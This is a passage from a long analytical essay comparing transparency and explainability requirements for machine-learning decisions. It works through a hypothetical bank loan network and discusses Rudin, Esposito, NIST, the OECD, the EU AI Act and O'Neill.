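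Wachter and colleagues say a counterfactual should ideally change as little as possible, but it isn't obvious how to measure the size of a change. In dollars, $10,000 more in the bank is a much smaller change than $50,000 more in income, but an applicant who is about to start a well-paid job might find the income easier. They therefore suggest it may be more helpful to offer several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. To find counterfactuals for the network, the bank would have to search for small changes to the application that turn the refusal into a loan.

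SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, while a counterfactual compares her with a slightly different version of herself who gets the loan. Neither comparison necessarily gives her an adequate reason.

### Explaining without transparency

All three post hoc methods can work by running the model on chosen inputs and looking at the outputs. The bank can therefore explain a network that nobody can understand, and it doesn't have to publish the model. So a system can be explainable even if it isn't transparent in the disclosure sense or the understanding sense. Wachter and colleagues think this helps to reconcile the applicant's interests with those of companies that want to protect trade secrets.

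A model that is transparent in Lipton's sense is usually explainable too, because people who can follow its mechanism can use it to explain the output. Understanding only the learning procedure is not enough, however. The linear model with 5,000 inputs has algorithmic transparency but still gives the applicant no usable reason. Explainability also depends on the audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that even a linear model may need post hoc explanations, mainly visual ones, when the readers are not experts.

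So Lipton's scheme and the European guidelines largely agree that an unexplainable system is not transparent, or at least not fully. They differ on whether explaining an opaque system's decision makes the system more transparent. Under the guidelines, an accurate letter about the network's decision would count towards the bank's transparency, because explainability is one component of transparency. For Lipton, the letter may make the decision interpretable, but the network remains just as opaque. If a regulator demands "a transparent model", a bank following the guidelines might therefore improve its letters, while one following Lipton might switch to a simpler model.

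### Rudin's reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks we should ask for the simpler model when decisions deeply affect people's lives. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues against relying on post hoc explanations at all in such cases.

Her main argument is that an explanation simpler than the black box it explains cannot be completely faithful to it. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, the bank could use the explanation instead of the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and an applicant may have no way of knowing whether it is wrong in her case.

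A model that matches all of another model's outputs may still fail to explain them, because the two can reach the same outputs from different inputs. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. She would prefer people to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

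This argument is persuasive against surrogates, but it doesn't apply to every post hoc method. A counterfactual doesn't imitate the network. If the network accepts the applicant once the bank raises the balance to $15,000, that is a fact about the network. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason. The best counterfactual for the applicant is the one she can achieve most easily, but the bank doesn't know how hard each change would be for her, and that may shift once she starts trying. This is a real drawback, but it makes counterfactuals incomplete but not false. The old scoring rule does better here because it lets her work out every option for herself.

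Simple models also make mistakes easier to find. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries on the long COMPAS questionnaire, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions.

The usual defence of black boxes is that they are more accurate. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept a trade-off between performance and transparency, and Mumuni and Mumuni say that accuracy and explainability generally move in opposite directions. If that held for loans, a simple model would have a price, because the bank would refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who would not. Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary, particularly for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. One of her examples is a short list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida.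 It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three priors

It predicts no arrest for everyone else, and its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. In another example, a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that black boxes did no better on the data.

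She also offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. A limited dataset often allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, and she calls this group of models a Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can follow. Finding that model may take a lot of computing and expertise, but she thinks it is worth the effort when the stakes are high.

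The two sides partly agree. Mumuni and Mumuni acknowledge that simple models are competitive on simpler problems, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, although she thinks engineers can make those networks somewhat interpretable too. Her case is strongest for the kind of data that lenders mostly use. Lipton had already noted that FICO trained its own credit models with logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model, and gave interpretability as a reason. These few examples don't prove that a simple model would match this bank's network, but they make it unreasonable for the bank to assume that it wouldn't without testing one.

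Rudin's proposals would make banks run that test. One would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would only require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, words the stricter rule so that the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. That is a much heavier burden, because a bank can show that the simple models it tried were less accurate, but it can hardly show that no better one could be found. Rudin and her co-authors expect that organizations would then rarely, if ever, use black boxes for such decisions.

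If Rudin is right, then at least when the stakes are high, an opaque model is not properly explained, and transparency is the only one of Lipton's two routes left. A simple model would not be enough, because Rudin also objects to secrecy. She suspects that COMPAS is simple enough to follow and that only its owner's secrecy makes it a black box. To satisfy her, the bank would have to go back to something like its old scoring rule and let the applicant see it.

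## The view that the two are separate requirements

Rudin wants a bank's model to be both simple and public, but it could be one without the other. The bank could publish a neural network that nobody can understand, or keep a simple rule secret and tell each rejected applicant why she failed it. Some writers and standards bodies conclude that transparency and explainability are separate requirements, and that neither is part of the other or a means of achieving it. Mittelstadt's version of this view separates how a model works from how people built and govern it.

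Defenders of the view that explainability and transparency are separate requirements need two examples, a transparent system that nobody can explain and an explainable system that is not transparent. Only the first would show that a system can be transparent without being explainable. Most of the philosophical and technical work, however, has gone into explaining systems that are not transparent.

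### How NIST, the OECD and UNESCO put it

The clearest official statement comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. "Accountable and transparent" is one of them and "explainable and interpretable" is another. NIST calls transparency, explainability and interpretability "distinct characteristics that support each other" and assigns a question to each:

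- Transparency can answer what happened in the system.
- Explainability can answer how the system made a decision.
- Interpretability can answer why it made the decision, and what the decision means to the user.

In the loan case, an account of what happened would be that the network received certain figures about the applicant and produced a refusal, which the bank adopted. An account of how it happened would describe the mechanism that led from the figures to the refusal. An account of why it happened might be that her balance was too low for the bank to expect repayment. The bank's letter would therefore provide interpretability in NIST's vocabulary, but most technical writers would call it a post hoc explanation.

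The three questions are easier to tell apart than the definitions behind them. NIST defines transparency in the disclosure sense, as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. But NIST adds that "meaningful transparency" gives people information suited to their role or knowledge, and it expects transparency to promote understanding. It also counts the model's structure as part of what transparency covers, and that structure seems hard to describe without saying something about how the system makes decisions.

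NIST has also changed how it distinguishes transparency from explainability. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, and explainability to whether people can easily understand the model's operations. It is now revising its 2023 framework, so the distinction may change again.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, names the two side by side. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which member governments last revised in May 2024, has a principle headed "Transparency and explainability". The text under the heading never uses the word "explainability". It asks organizations to commit to "transparency and responsible disclosure", and to that end to provide information for four purposes:

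- to give people a general understanding of AI systems
- to make them aware that they are dealing with one
- to let those affected understand an output, where this is feasible and useful
- to let those whom an output harms challenge it

Giving understandable reasons is thus part of how an organization is transparent. Despite its heading, the principle fits the view that explainability is part of transparency better than the view that the two are separate.

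The OECD's own commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, separates the two more clearly. It says that transparency "carries multiple meanings", and uses the word to mean telling people when AI is in use and enabling them to understand how a system is developed, trained, operated and deployed. Explainability means enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. Both definitions involve understanding, but transparency concerns the system in general and explainability concerns a particular outcome. The commentary also says that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, partly because they may be too technical to be useful. A bank that published only its network's weights would still be missing most of what the OECD asks for.

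*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2025), published on the OECD's website, treats the explainability of information as one requirement of algorithmic transparency rather than as separate from it. The paper carries a disclaimer that the opinions are only its authors'.

UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and cultural agency, also pairs the two words in a single principle and calls them closely related. When a system affects someone in a way that is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk, UNESCO wants the decision to come with a meaningful explanation so that the outcome can count as transparent. If a loan refusal is that serious, it is not transparent unless the applicant gets an explanation.

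Of these three bodies, only NIST states outright that the requirements are distinct. The other two join the words with "and" in their headings, which shows that the drafters thought both worth including. They may still have had one requirement in mind, as people can when they write "terms and conditions".

### Esposito's argument from human explanations

The official texts separate the two requirements only in their wording, whereas Elena Esposito, a sociologist at the universities of Bielefeld and Bologna, argues for the separation. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023), she rejects the assumptions that nobody can explain an opaque system and that explaining a system makes it transparent. She calls a system transparent if its workings are accessible to its users, so that people with enough information and skill can know what it does and why. This is close to Lipton's use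 of the word.

Like Lipton, Esposito begins with how people explain themselves. A loan officer who gives a reason for a refusal reveals neither her neurons nor her thoughts. Esposito relies on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that thoughts never pass from one person to another. Each listener builds their own understanding from what the speaker communicates. People are therefore always opaque to one another, yet they communicate well enough.

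When communication breaks down, somebody asks for an explanation, which is a further communication that restates what the speaker did in terms that suit the question. Luhmann called explanations "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity", meaning roughly that the listener can do more with them. For Esposito, an explanation succeeds if the listener "understands enough to respond, object, elaborate". This doesn't require access to the speaker's mind, so she considers it a double standard to demand that machines reveal their workings. The machine, or a procedure attached to it, need only produce reformulations that answer the user's questions, and different users will need different ones.

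In an earlier article, *Transparency versus explanation*, Esposito (2021) argues that access to the workings would not help much anyway, because most users would not understand most systems even if the law forced companies to open all their data and procedures. Most people have never understood the inside of the machines they use, and she does not think this was ever a problem in itself. Unlike earlier machines, algorithms make decisions, for example about who gets credit, and she holds that these decisions need explaining, while the internal processes do not.

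Lipton warned that people can give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with their decisions, and such reasons can pass Esposito's test for success. Suppose the network refused the applicant because of her postcode, but the bank tells her the reason was her balance. Although the explanation is false, it passes Esposito's test as communication because she understands it well enough to respond and object. She may save for a year, apply again and get another refusal.

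Esposito says that the information in an explanation will usually differ from the information the machine used. That difference is harmless in itself, because the explanation can still be true, as an accurate counterfactual is. Her argument is therefore best read with the added condition that the explanation be true. With that condition, it shows that one can explain a decision without revealing the mechanism that produced it.

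Esposito also claims little for such explanations. They "are only communications", she writes, and a successful one lets users make sense of what the machine communicates but doesn't ensure that they will use it in the right way. She says that explainable AI does not guarantee responsible AI, and leaves open whether the consequences for society will be good or bad. So the applicant might receive an explanation that meets all of Esposito's criteria and still have no evidence that the bank treats people fairly. Finding that out would require other information about the network. This is a better reason for keeping two requirements than her main argument, because it gives each requirement a purpose.

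The main argument also addresses only one direction of the relationship. Even if explainability does not require transparency, transparency might still require explainability, just as having a son requires being a parent even though a parent need not have a son. To show that the requirements are fully independent, we also need an example of a transparent system that nobody can explain.

### Four combinations

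If "transparent" has the disclosure sense, the loan case provides all four combinations.

| | The applicant can get reasons | Nobody can give her reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is public** | The bank publishes its scoring rule | The bank publishes the network |
| **The model is secret** | The bank hides the scoring rule but sends a letter with the reason | The bank hides the network and sends only a refusal |

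The published rule meets both requirements, and hardly anyone would defend the secret network that gives no reasons. The argument that the requirements are separate depends on the other two cases, the hidden rule with a letter giving reasons and the published network without one, each of which meets only one requirement.

### Reasons from a secret rule

Giving good reasons while keeping the rule secret is harder than it looks. Suppose the bank hides its scoring rule but truthfully tells the applicant that she would have qualified with a balance of $14,000 at her present income of $50,000, or with an income of $100,000 at her present balance of $4,000. If she guesses that the rule is linear, she can reconstruct it from these two facts. Between the two cases, income rises by $50,000 and the balance she needs falls by $10,000, so each extra $10,000 of income replaces $2,000 of balance. The bank's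 whole lending policy is that the required balance, in thousands of dollars, equals 24 − 2 × income, with income in tens of thousands.

Rudin has since worked on this problem. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) accept that lenders will not use interpretable models that competitors can easily copy, and fear that they will stay with black boxes and unfaithful explanations. They therefore look for explanations that are always faithful but reveal as little of the model as possible. By "transparent" they mean that outsiders can see or easily reconstruct the model, so the hidden rule with a letter is interpretable but not transparent in their sense.

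The method applies to models that are lists of rules, each with one or more conditions. The bank refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. An explanation is also a list of conditions, and it counts as faithful if it contains every condition of some rule that the applicant meets. It may also contain other conditions, provided they are true of her.

In their example, a bank refuses anyone with an income under $5,000. It tells one such applicant, who is 20 or younger, that it refused her because her income is under $5,000 and she is 20 or younger. This is correct as a general statement, since the bank does refuse everyone who fits that description, but it conceals that the bank also refuses everyone over 20 with an income under $5,000.

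The method searches for the extra conditions that make the explanation fit as few people in the training data as possible, within a length limit. An explanation that fits fewer people reveals less about how the bank treats others. On three credit datasets, these explanations covered fewer of the refused applicants than the rules alone did.

Zhong and colleagues also checked faithfulness by treating the explanations as rules for refusing people. Their own explanations never refused anyone whom the model accepted. Explanations from LIME wrongly refused 19.78% of the accepted applicants in one dataset, 15.71% in another and 3.33% in the third. Zhong and colleagues' kind of faithfulness guarantees zero wrong refusals, because anyone who meets all the conditions of a padded explanation must also meet the real rule inside it, whereas LIME offers no such guarantee.

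### Whether the added condition misleads

Most people who read "because your income is under $5,000 and you are 20 or younger" would think their age had counted against them. A 20-year-old might wait until her birthday and reapply with the same income, and the bank would refuse her again. She might also complain of age discrimination, although the rule ignores age. Zhong and colleagues list improving one's situation and considering legal action among the uses of their explanations, and the added age condition could mislead her about both.

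Their defence is that the bank could split its rule refusing people with an income under $5,000 into two, one for those who are 20 or younger and one for those over 20. The new model would make the same decisions as the old one, and the explanation would then be one of its rules, word for word. They also say that the explanation need give only one reason and should come with a notice that there may be others.

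The defence shows that the explanation is true of an equivalent model, but age makes no difference in that model either, since it refuses people on both sides of the age cutoff. The same reasoning would let the bank cite any fact it had recorded about her. It could split the rule by day of birth and tell her that it refused her because her income is under $5,000 and she was born on a Tuesday. The notice about other reasons helps a little, since a careful reader would realize that another rule might apply to her when she turns 21. But it doesn't tell her that one certainly will, or that her age was irrelevant.

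So the reason is misleading, but not false in the way a letter naming the wrong input would be. It includes the condition that mattered, and if she raises her income above $5,000, that rule will no longer apply to her. In the terms of the ISO/IEC draft, the padded reason states sufficient grounds for the refusal, but an ordinary reader will take it as a list of causes. The bank could avoid much of the harm by marking income as the condition she would have to change, but that would reveal what the padding was meant to hide.

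The two requirements can't be fully separate, because a reason for one decision is also information about the model. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that explanations tend to reveal how the model treats a whole group of cases. The exception they mention is an explanation so specific that it covers only people with exactly the applicant's credit history. That would keep the bank's secret, but it would tell the applicant almost nothing. A further worry is that companies may use such explanations to protect their secrecy. A bank can explain its decisions without publishing its model, but it can't explain them well without disclosing something about it.

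### A published network without reasons

Lenders rarely publish their networks, so the best real examples of this combination are large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. One such model, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion weights, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where language models' data come from. Anyone with enough computing power can inspect every weight and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

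Publishing the weights is far from full disclosure, though. Hohensinner and colleagues describe a "transparency gap" where people can get the model but not its training data, since the weights do not show which sources were used. They also point out that researchers who can run a model on their own machines are better able to investigate how it works, so disclosure may eventually lead to explanations even if it does not contain any.

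Researchers at Stanford and other universities use the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose, scoring them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines transparency as public access to information and distinguishes it from openness, defined as public access to at least the weights. Releasing the weights earns one point out of 100. The project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release their weights, and gives 72 to Writer, which sells to businesses and keeps its weights closed.

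Nearly all the indicators measure whether a company has disclosed something, such as the size of its training data, the energy it used or its policy on whistleblowers. A few also cover conduct, such as whether the company tested the model for risks before releasing it. None measures whether a user can get an understandable reason for an output. The closest indicator is whether users can see the intermediate text that some models generate before answering, but a company gets the point for making that text available even if it does not accurately describe how the model reached the answer.

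In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues also dropped the earlier indicators about justifications and appeals in the enforcement of companies' usage policies, which had been closer to explanation. They replaced them with indicators about how often companies enforce the policies and how the policies vary between regions.

Wan and colleagues tightened several of the index's indicators because companies had been earning points for empty statements, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". But even useful information about a company does not explain why its model produced a particular output. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, for an open-weight model whose data, computing and costs it had described in detail. It could have earned all those points even if nobody could explain anything the model wrote. IBM's model is therefore a much better example of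 transparency without explainability than DeepSeek's, if we accept the index's definition of transparency.

### Whether the cases prove that the requirements are separate

Someone who uses "transparency" in the understanding sense will describe the same cases differently. They will say that the published network is not transparent to an applicant who wants to contest the reason for her refusal, and that the hidden rule is transparent to her if an accurate letter tells her enough to do so. In this sense, the system in all four combinations is transparent to her exactly when she can get adequate reasons, whether or not the model is public. The table therefore shows only that publishing a model is different from explaining it, which nobody denies. The stronger conclusion, that the two requirements are separate, depends on assuming the disclosure sense.

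A better argument uses the OECD's distinction between understanding a system in general and understanding a particular outcome. The auditor who can follow the network's test records has the first kind of understanding, even if nobody has the second. Conversely, the applicant may understand her refusal while nobody outside the software company knows whether it tested the network. Both cases take transparency to mean understanding, so the argument does not depend on counting an unreadable file as transparent.

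Those who think explainability is part of transparency can still accept that a bank can have any one of the three components in the European guidelines without the others. A car can have wheels and no engine, but that doesn't show that an engine is not part of a car. To refute their view, critics would have to show that a system can be fully transparent without being explainable, and that depends on what "transparent" means.

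The two views thus agree about what the bank with the published network has and has not done. Under NIST's scheme, the bank would be transparent but not explainable, while under the European guidelines it would not be fully transparent. The choice between the views matters most when a law or contract uses only one of the words. If a statute requires only "transparency" and a court treats explainability as a separate requirement, the bank may be able to comply by disclosing information about the network without giving the applicant a reason. Legislators who hold that the requirements are separate therefore need to write both into the law.

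## The objection that explanations are replacing disclosure

Some critics doubt that writing both requirements into the law would be enough. They think that companies and public bodies explain themselves to avoid disclosing anything, and that the law increasingly lets them. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, who are scholars of law and public governance, make the fullest case for this objection in *Reclaiming transparency* (2022). They were writing about the European Union's AI Act while it was still a draft.

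### Two logics

Busuioc and colleagues hold that transparency originally meant visibility, and they distinguish two "logics" that now compete to define it. Under the logic of disclosure, outsiders see the material themselves, such as minutes, datasets or source code. The holder's only role is to grant access, through a public register or in answer to a request. Under the logic of communication, the holder keeps the material hidden and describes it to people, deciding what to include, what to leave out and what slant to give the description.

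The logic of disclosure is close to the disclosure sense of transparency. The logic of communication differs from the understanding sense because it concerns who produced the information, not whether the audience understands it. For example, when the bank published its old scoring rule, applicants saw the rule and understood it without anyone describing it to them.

With complex models, seeing a model no longer meant understanding it. Busuioc and colleagues think scholars and policy-makers responded by redefining transparency as explanation, and they cite the European expert group, which made explainability a component of transparency. Post hoc methods then allowed companies to explain a model without disclosing it. Wachter and colleagues counted this as an advantage, but Busuioc and colleagues see it as the danger, because once an explanation counts as transparency, disclosure looks unnecessary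 and secrecy looks respectable. Nobody outside the company can check the explanation, and the company often has the most to lose from an unflattering one.

They add that different post hoc methods can pick out different inputs as crucial to the same decision, and so can two developers who use the same method. A bank that chooses the method and how to apply it can therefore favour the explanation that suits it.

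### The central bank and the benefits scandal

Busuioc and colleagues give the European Central Bank as an example of an institution that preferred explaining to disclosing. Under pressure to become more transparent, the bank resisted giving access to raw information. Its annual reports defined transparency as "not only releasing information, but also structuring that information" so that the public can understand it. Taken literally, this definition requires both release and explanation, but the bank offered explanation in place of release. Busuioc and colleagues say that they do not want to disavow accessible information, and they object only to using it as a substitute for disclosure.

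Their other main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess benefit claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Some of the wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. Officials told people who challenged the decisions that they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified the decisions "because the algorithm said so".

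The scandal shows how much harm secrecy can do, but it doesn't show explanations replacing disclosure, because the families received neither. It instead supports the point that officials cannot explain algorithms whose workings are hidden from them. The Netherlands Court of Auditors, which Busuioc and colleagues quote, found that ministries with outsourced algorithms knew little about them and referred questions about quality to the supplier. A bank that buys its network may be in the same position. Unless the software company discloses enough to the bank, the bank's letter to the applicant can only repeat what the company has told it.

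The claim that explanations replace disclosure therefore rests mostly on the central bank example and an argument about incentives. Proving it would require cases in which an institution would have opened its records if it had not been allowed to explain itself instead. Lenders may not be such a case, because Zhong, Chen and Rudin expect them to keep using black boxes if the alternative is a model that competitors can copy. A bank that could no longer satisfy anyone with letters of explanation might then offer nothing.

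### Why disclosure may inform nobody

In her 2002 BBC lecture *Trust and Transparency*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency can give people more ways to deceive the public. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a British Academy briefing, she writes that transparency is "only a matter of putting content in the public domain". People with less time or knowledge often cannot find the content, understand it or judge it. She concludes that we need "actual communication rather than transparency".

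O'Neill has since set out what communication requires. As Aytac (2023) summarizes her book on digital communication, there are three conditions:

- accessibility, which means that the message reaches its recipients
- intelligibility, which means that they can understand it
- assessability, which means that they can judge it

A bank that publishes its neural network and says nothing else meets the requirement of transparency but not that of explainability, because it has not explained its decision to the applicant.

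Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops O'Neill's further point that transparency makes people conceal their actual reasons and invent others for the public. If the bank had to publish its loan officers' notes, the officers would soon leave out their real reasons and write what the public would accept. This is a problem for Busuioc and colleagues, who value raw material partly because officials have had fewer opportunities to doctor it. Their point holds better for a network than for notes or minutes, since a network produces the same outputs no matter who inspects its weights. But the designers could still consider how inputs will look when choosing them.

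Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), list ten limits of transparency as a way to hold systems to account. Several apply directly to disclosure:

- An organization can bury the important facts, as when it answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper.
- Disclosure achieves little against those who can withstand exposure. Data brokers, who trade in personal information, have so far proved stronger than the calls for transparency.
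- It leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out what it means for them.
- Complete access may not bring understanding. After Google's photo app labelled Black people "gorillas", engineers with full access to the system could not say precisely where the problem arose.
- Publishing a system's code, training data and test data shows only how it works at one moment, and many systems keep changing.

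They also object to the idea that the truth about a system lies inside it. A system includes people, institutions and practices as well as code, so they recommend looking "across" it. The bank's network only produces an output. The bank's cut-off and whether loan officers dare to overrule the network determine if that output decides an application, and nobody could learn either from the weights.

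Busuioc and colleagues quote the phrase "unnecessary and always insufficient" as an example of scholars rejecting a look inside the black box. Ananny and Crawford wrote "*sometimes* unnecessary and always insufficient", and they allow that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. Omitting "sometimes" makes critics of relying on disclosure alone look like opponents of disclosure. Busuioc and colleagues also call transparency necessary but insufficient for accountability, so the two sides are closer here than the quotation suggests.

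### Journalists, experts and courts as interpreters

Busuioc and colleagues grant that most citizens would not understand a disclosed model. They reply that journalists, academics, campaign groups and courts can examine the model, interpret it for citizens, test the institution's claims about it and raise the alarm.

Disclosure is only the start of accountability. *Reclaiming transparency* relies on the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* quotes. Under this definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. If a disclosure reveals wrongdoing and nothing happens, Busuioc and colleagues blame the forum, not the disclosure. That fairly answers the data broker example, but it means a call for disclosure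 is incomplete until someone names the forum that will act on it.

The risk program COMPAS is their best evidence. Skilled, interested journalists and computer scientists tried to reconstruct it from outside. Busuioc and colleagues quote one verdict: "COMPAS may still be biased, but we can't tell". The audience that O'Neill worries may be missing was present in this case, but it did not have the model.

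They also answer the worry that people will game a model once they know how it works. Following Rudin, they point out that someone who "games" a well-designed credit score by clearing an overdraft has done what the lender wanted, and that nobody can game a fixed fact such as a past record. Models that rely on poor proxies, such as water use as a sign of benefits fraud, are the easiest to game. This argument works for the bank's old scoring rule, but it is less reassuring for a network with several hundred inputs, because some of them may be poor proxies. An opponent of secrecy could reply that this is a reason to examine the network.

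The reply is weaker when nobody has a reason to examine the system. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that there is "no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". A national benefits system will attract reporters, but a mid-sized bank's loan model may not, and a single refused loan almost certainly won't. Even experts who examine a complex network may be unable to say why it refused one person.

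An applicant who relies on an expert's report, such as a journalist's, still has to take someone else's word. But the journalist does not share the bank's interest in the answer, and a rival journalist can examine the same material and contradict her.

### Who controls the bank's letter and who can check it

O'Neill and her opponents use the word "communication" differently. *Reclaiming transparency* uses it for an account that the secret-keeper controls and the listener passively receives. O'Neill requires that recipients be able to assess what they hear, and First of the Month's *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication*, a review of her book, quotes her as adding that they need ways to "check and challenge" it. A letter that nobody can verify therefore fails her test too. *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, a chapter by O'Neill, even calls transparency "an effective antidote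 to secrecy". The sides differ in emphasis, since O'Neill worries more that people can't use the material disclosed to them, and her opponents that they can't check the account they are given.

The second fear is serious even when the bank's letter is accurate. Suppose the bank writes, "We refused your application because your balance was too low." This is true, because the network would have accepted the applicant with a balance of $15,000. Suppose it would also have accepted her with her actual balance of $4,000 if her postcode had been different. The bank can choose which fact to mention, and it will prefer the balance because the postcode might prompt a discrimination complaint. The applicant receives a true reason that she can understand and act on, but she never learns the fact she would most want to show a lawyer. More faithful explanations would not solve this problem, because both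 explanations are already faithful.

An outsider who could run the network could find the effect of the postcode in a few minutes by changing only that entry and seeing whether the refusal became a loan. So the published network, which seemed useless to the applicant, helps her if someone else tests it for her. The test is reliable, however, only if the tester is sure that this is the same network that refused the applicant. If the bank has retrained it since, the test may give a different result, which is a practical consequence of Ananny and Crawford's point about systems that change.

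The test requires access to the network, but the bank doesn't have to publish it. Busuioc and colleagues similarly want independent supervisory authorities with real powers and expertise to have access in every case, and the public to have it in some. Giving an authority confidential access would protect the bank's trade secrets and still end its control over what outsiders can find out, although the applicant would have to trust the authority.

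### From the draft AI Act to the adopted one

Much of *Reclaiming transparency* criticizes the draft AI Act for following the logic of communication. The draft borrowed its methods from product safety law, so it mostly required providers to inform the organizations that use their systems (called "users" in the draft and "deployers" in the final text), with little attention to the people the systems affect. Lawmakers addressed some of the criticisms before they adopted the Act in 2024. The most important of these concern high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring.

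| Criticism of the draft | The adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Providers largely decide for themselves what makes a system "sufficiently transparent" | Providers still have this discretion |
| Affected people have no right to information | Deployers must tell people that they use such a system, and for many decisions must explain its role on request |
| Affected people cannot complain to the authorities | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain |
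| Public bodies need not register the systems they use | Public bodies must register their use of most such systems |
| Authorities must keep much of what they learn confidential | Authorities still have this duty |

The right to complain is the largest improvement. Busuioc and colleagues had warned that authorities would hear about faults mainly from the providers responsible for them, but an applicant who suspects discrimination can now complain to the authorities herself. The new rights to information are a smaller concession, because the notice and explanation they entitle her to both come from the deployer. With these rights, lawmakers required more of the communication that critics already thought excessive.

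Registration is a form of disclosure, but a limited one. SpringLex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) reproduces the Act's rule that the software company must register itself and its network in an EU database. The public can learn from the entry that the network exists and what it is for, but not how it treats applicants from different postcodes. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into restricted sections, which only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open, according to *Article 49, EU AI Act*. Busuioc and colleagues had argued that outside scrutiny would be weakest in these areas.

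Later critics are divided over the adopted Act. Makauskaite-Samuole (2025), in *Transparency in the Labyrinths of the EU AI Act*, sorts its provisions into zones and finds them fragmented and uneven overall. She thinks that what she calls the zero transparency zone, the uses the Act exempts altogether, is too broad, and that the rules for high-risk systems favour law enforcement. She still considers the Act progressive, though in need of more work. Svitych (2026), in *Blind transparency*, is much harsher. He argues that talk of transparency in the Act makes the policy look legitimate while it puts the AI industry's interests above citizens' rights, and that it favours experts and providers over public participation.

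Svitych analyses the Act's language. This can show whose concerns the drafters had in mind, but finding out whether companies use explanations to avoid disclosure would require studying what companies do. There will be little to study under the high-risk rules for some time, because a 2026 amendment postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry, the rules for stand-alone systems such as the bank's now apply from 2 December 2027.

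## The view that both matter only as means to justification and challenge

Critics of explanation fear that a bank can use a letter explaining its decision to avoid disclosing its model, and critics of disclosure point out that an applicant learns nothing from a file of the model's weights. Some philosophers conclude that neither explainability nor transparency is worth demanding for its own sake. They want each only as far as it helps people judge or challenge a decision.

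### Transparency as a condition for other values

In *The ethics of information transparency*, Turilli and Floridi (2009) argue that transparency is a "pro-ethical condition", one that can enable or impair ethical principles, rather than an ethical principle itself. Some disclosures have no ethical importance, such as a notification that an e-mail has arrived.

Disclosure matters because of its relation to ethical principles. Accountability, safety and informed consent depend on information. Nobody can hold a bank to account, for example, without knowing what it did. Privacy and copyright restrict the flow of information, though disclosure can also support privacy, as when a bank tells applicants who may see their data. Disclosure undermines these principles when it is false, incomplete or excessive. The energy company Enron published accounts that people could understand but that misrepresented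 its finances.

Turilli and Floridi define transparency as the disclosure of information, but they count something as information only if it is true, comprehensible, accessible and useful. A network's weights would be only data to the applicant, so publishing them would not inform her. They also want organizations to disclose how they produced their information. A bank that reports a 5% error rate, for example, should say how it measured the errors. Although their definition is based on disclosure, these requirements bring it close to the understanding sense of transparency.

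Floridi and other colleagues later proposed "explicability" as a principle for AI, alongside four principles from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) describes explicability as combining intelligibility, which concerns how a system works, with accountability, which concerns who is responsible for the way it works. A bank can provide one without the other, as when the applicant understands the scoring rule perfectly but the bank and the software company each blame the other for it. The inclusion of accountability may be why Floridi could call explicability a principle after denying that transparency was one.

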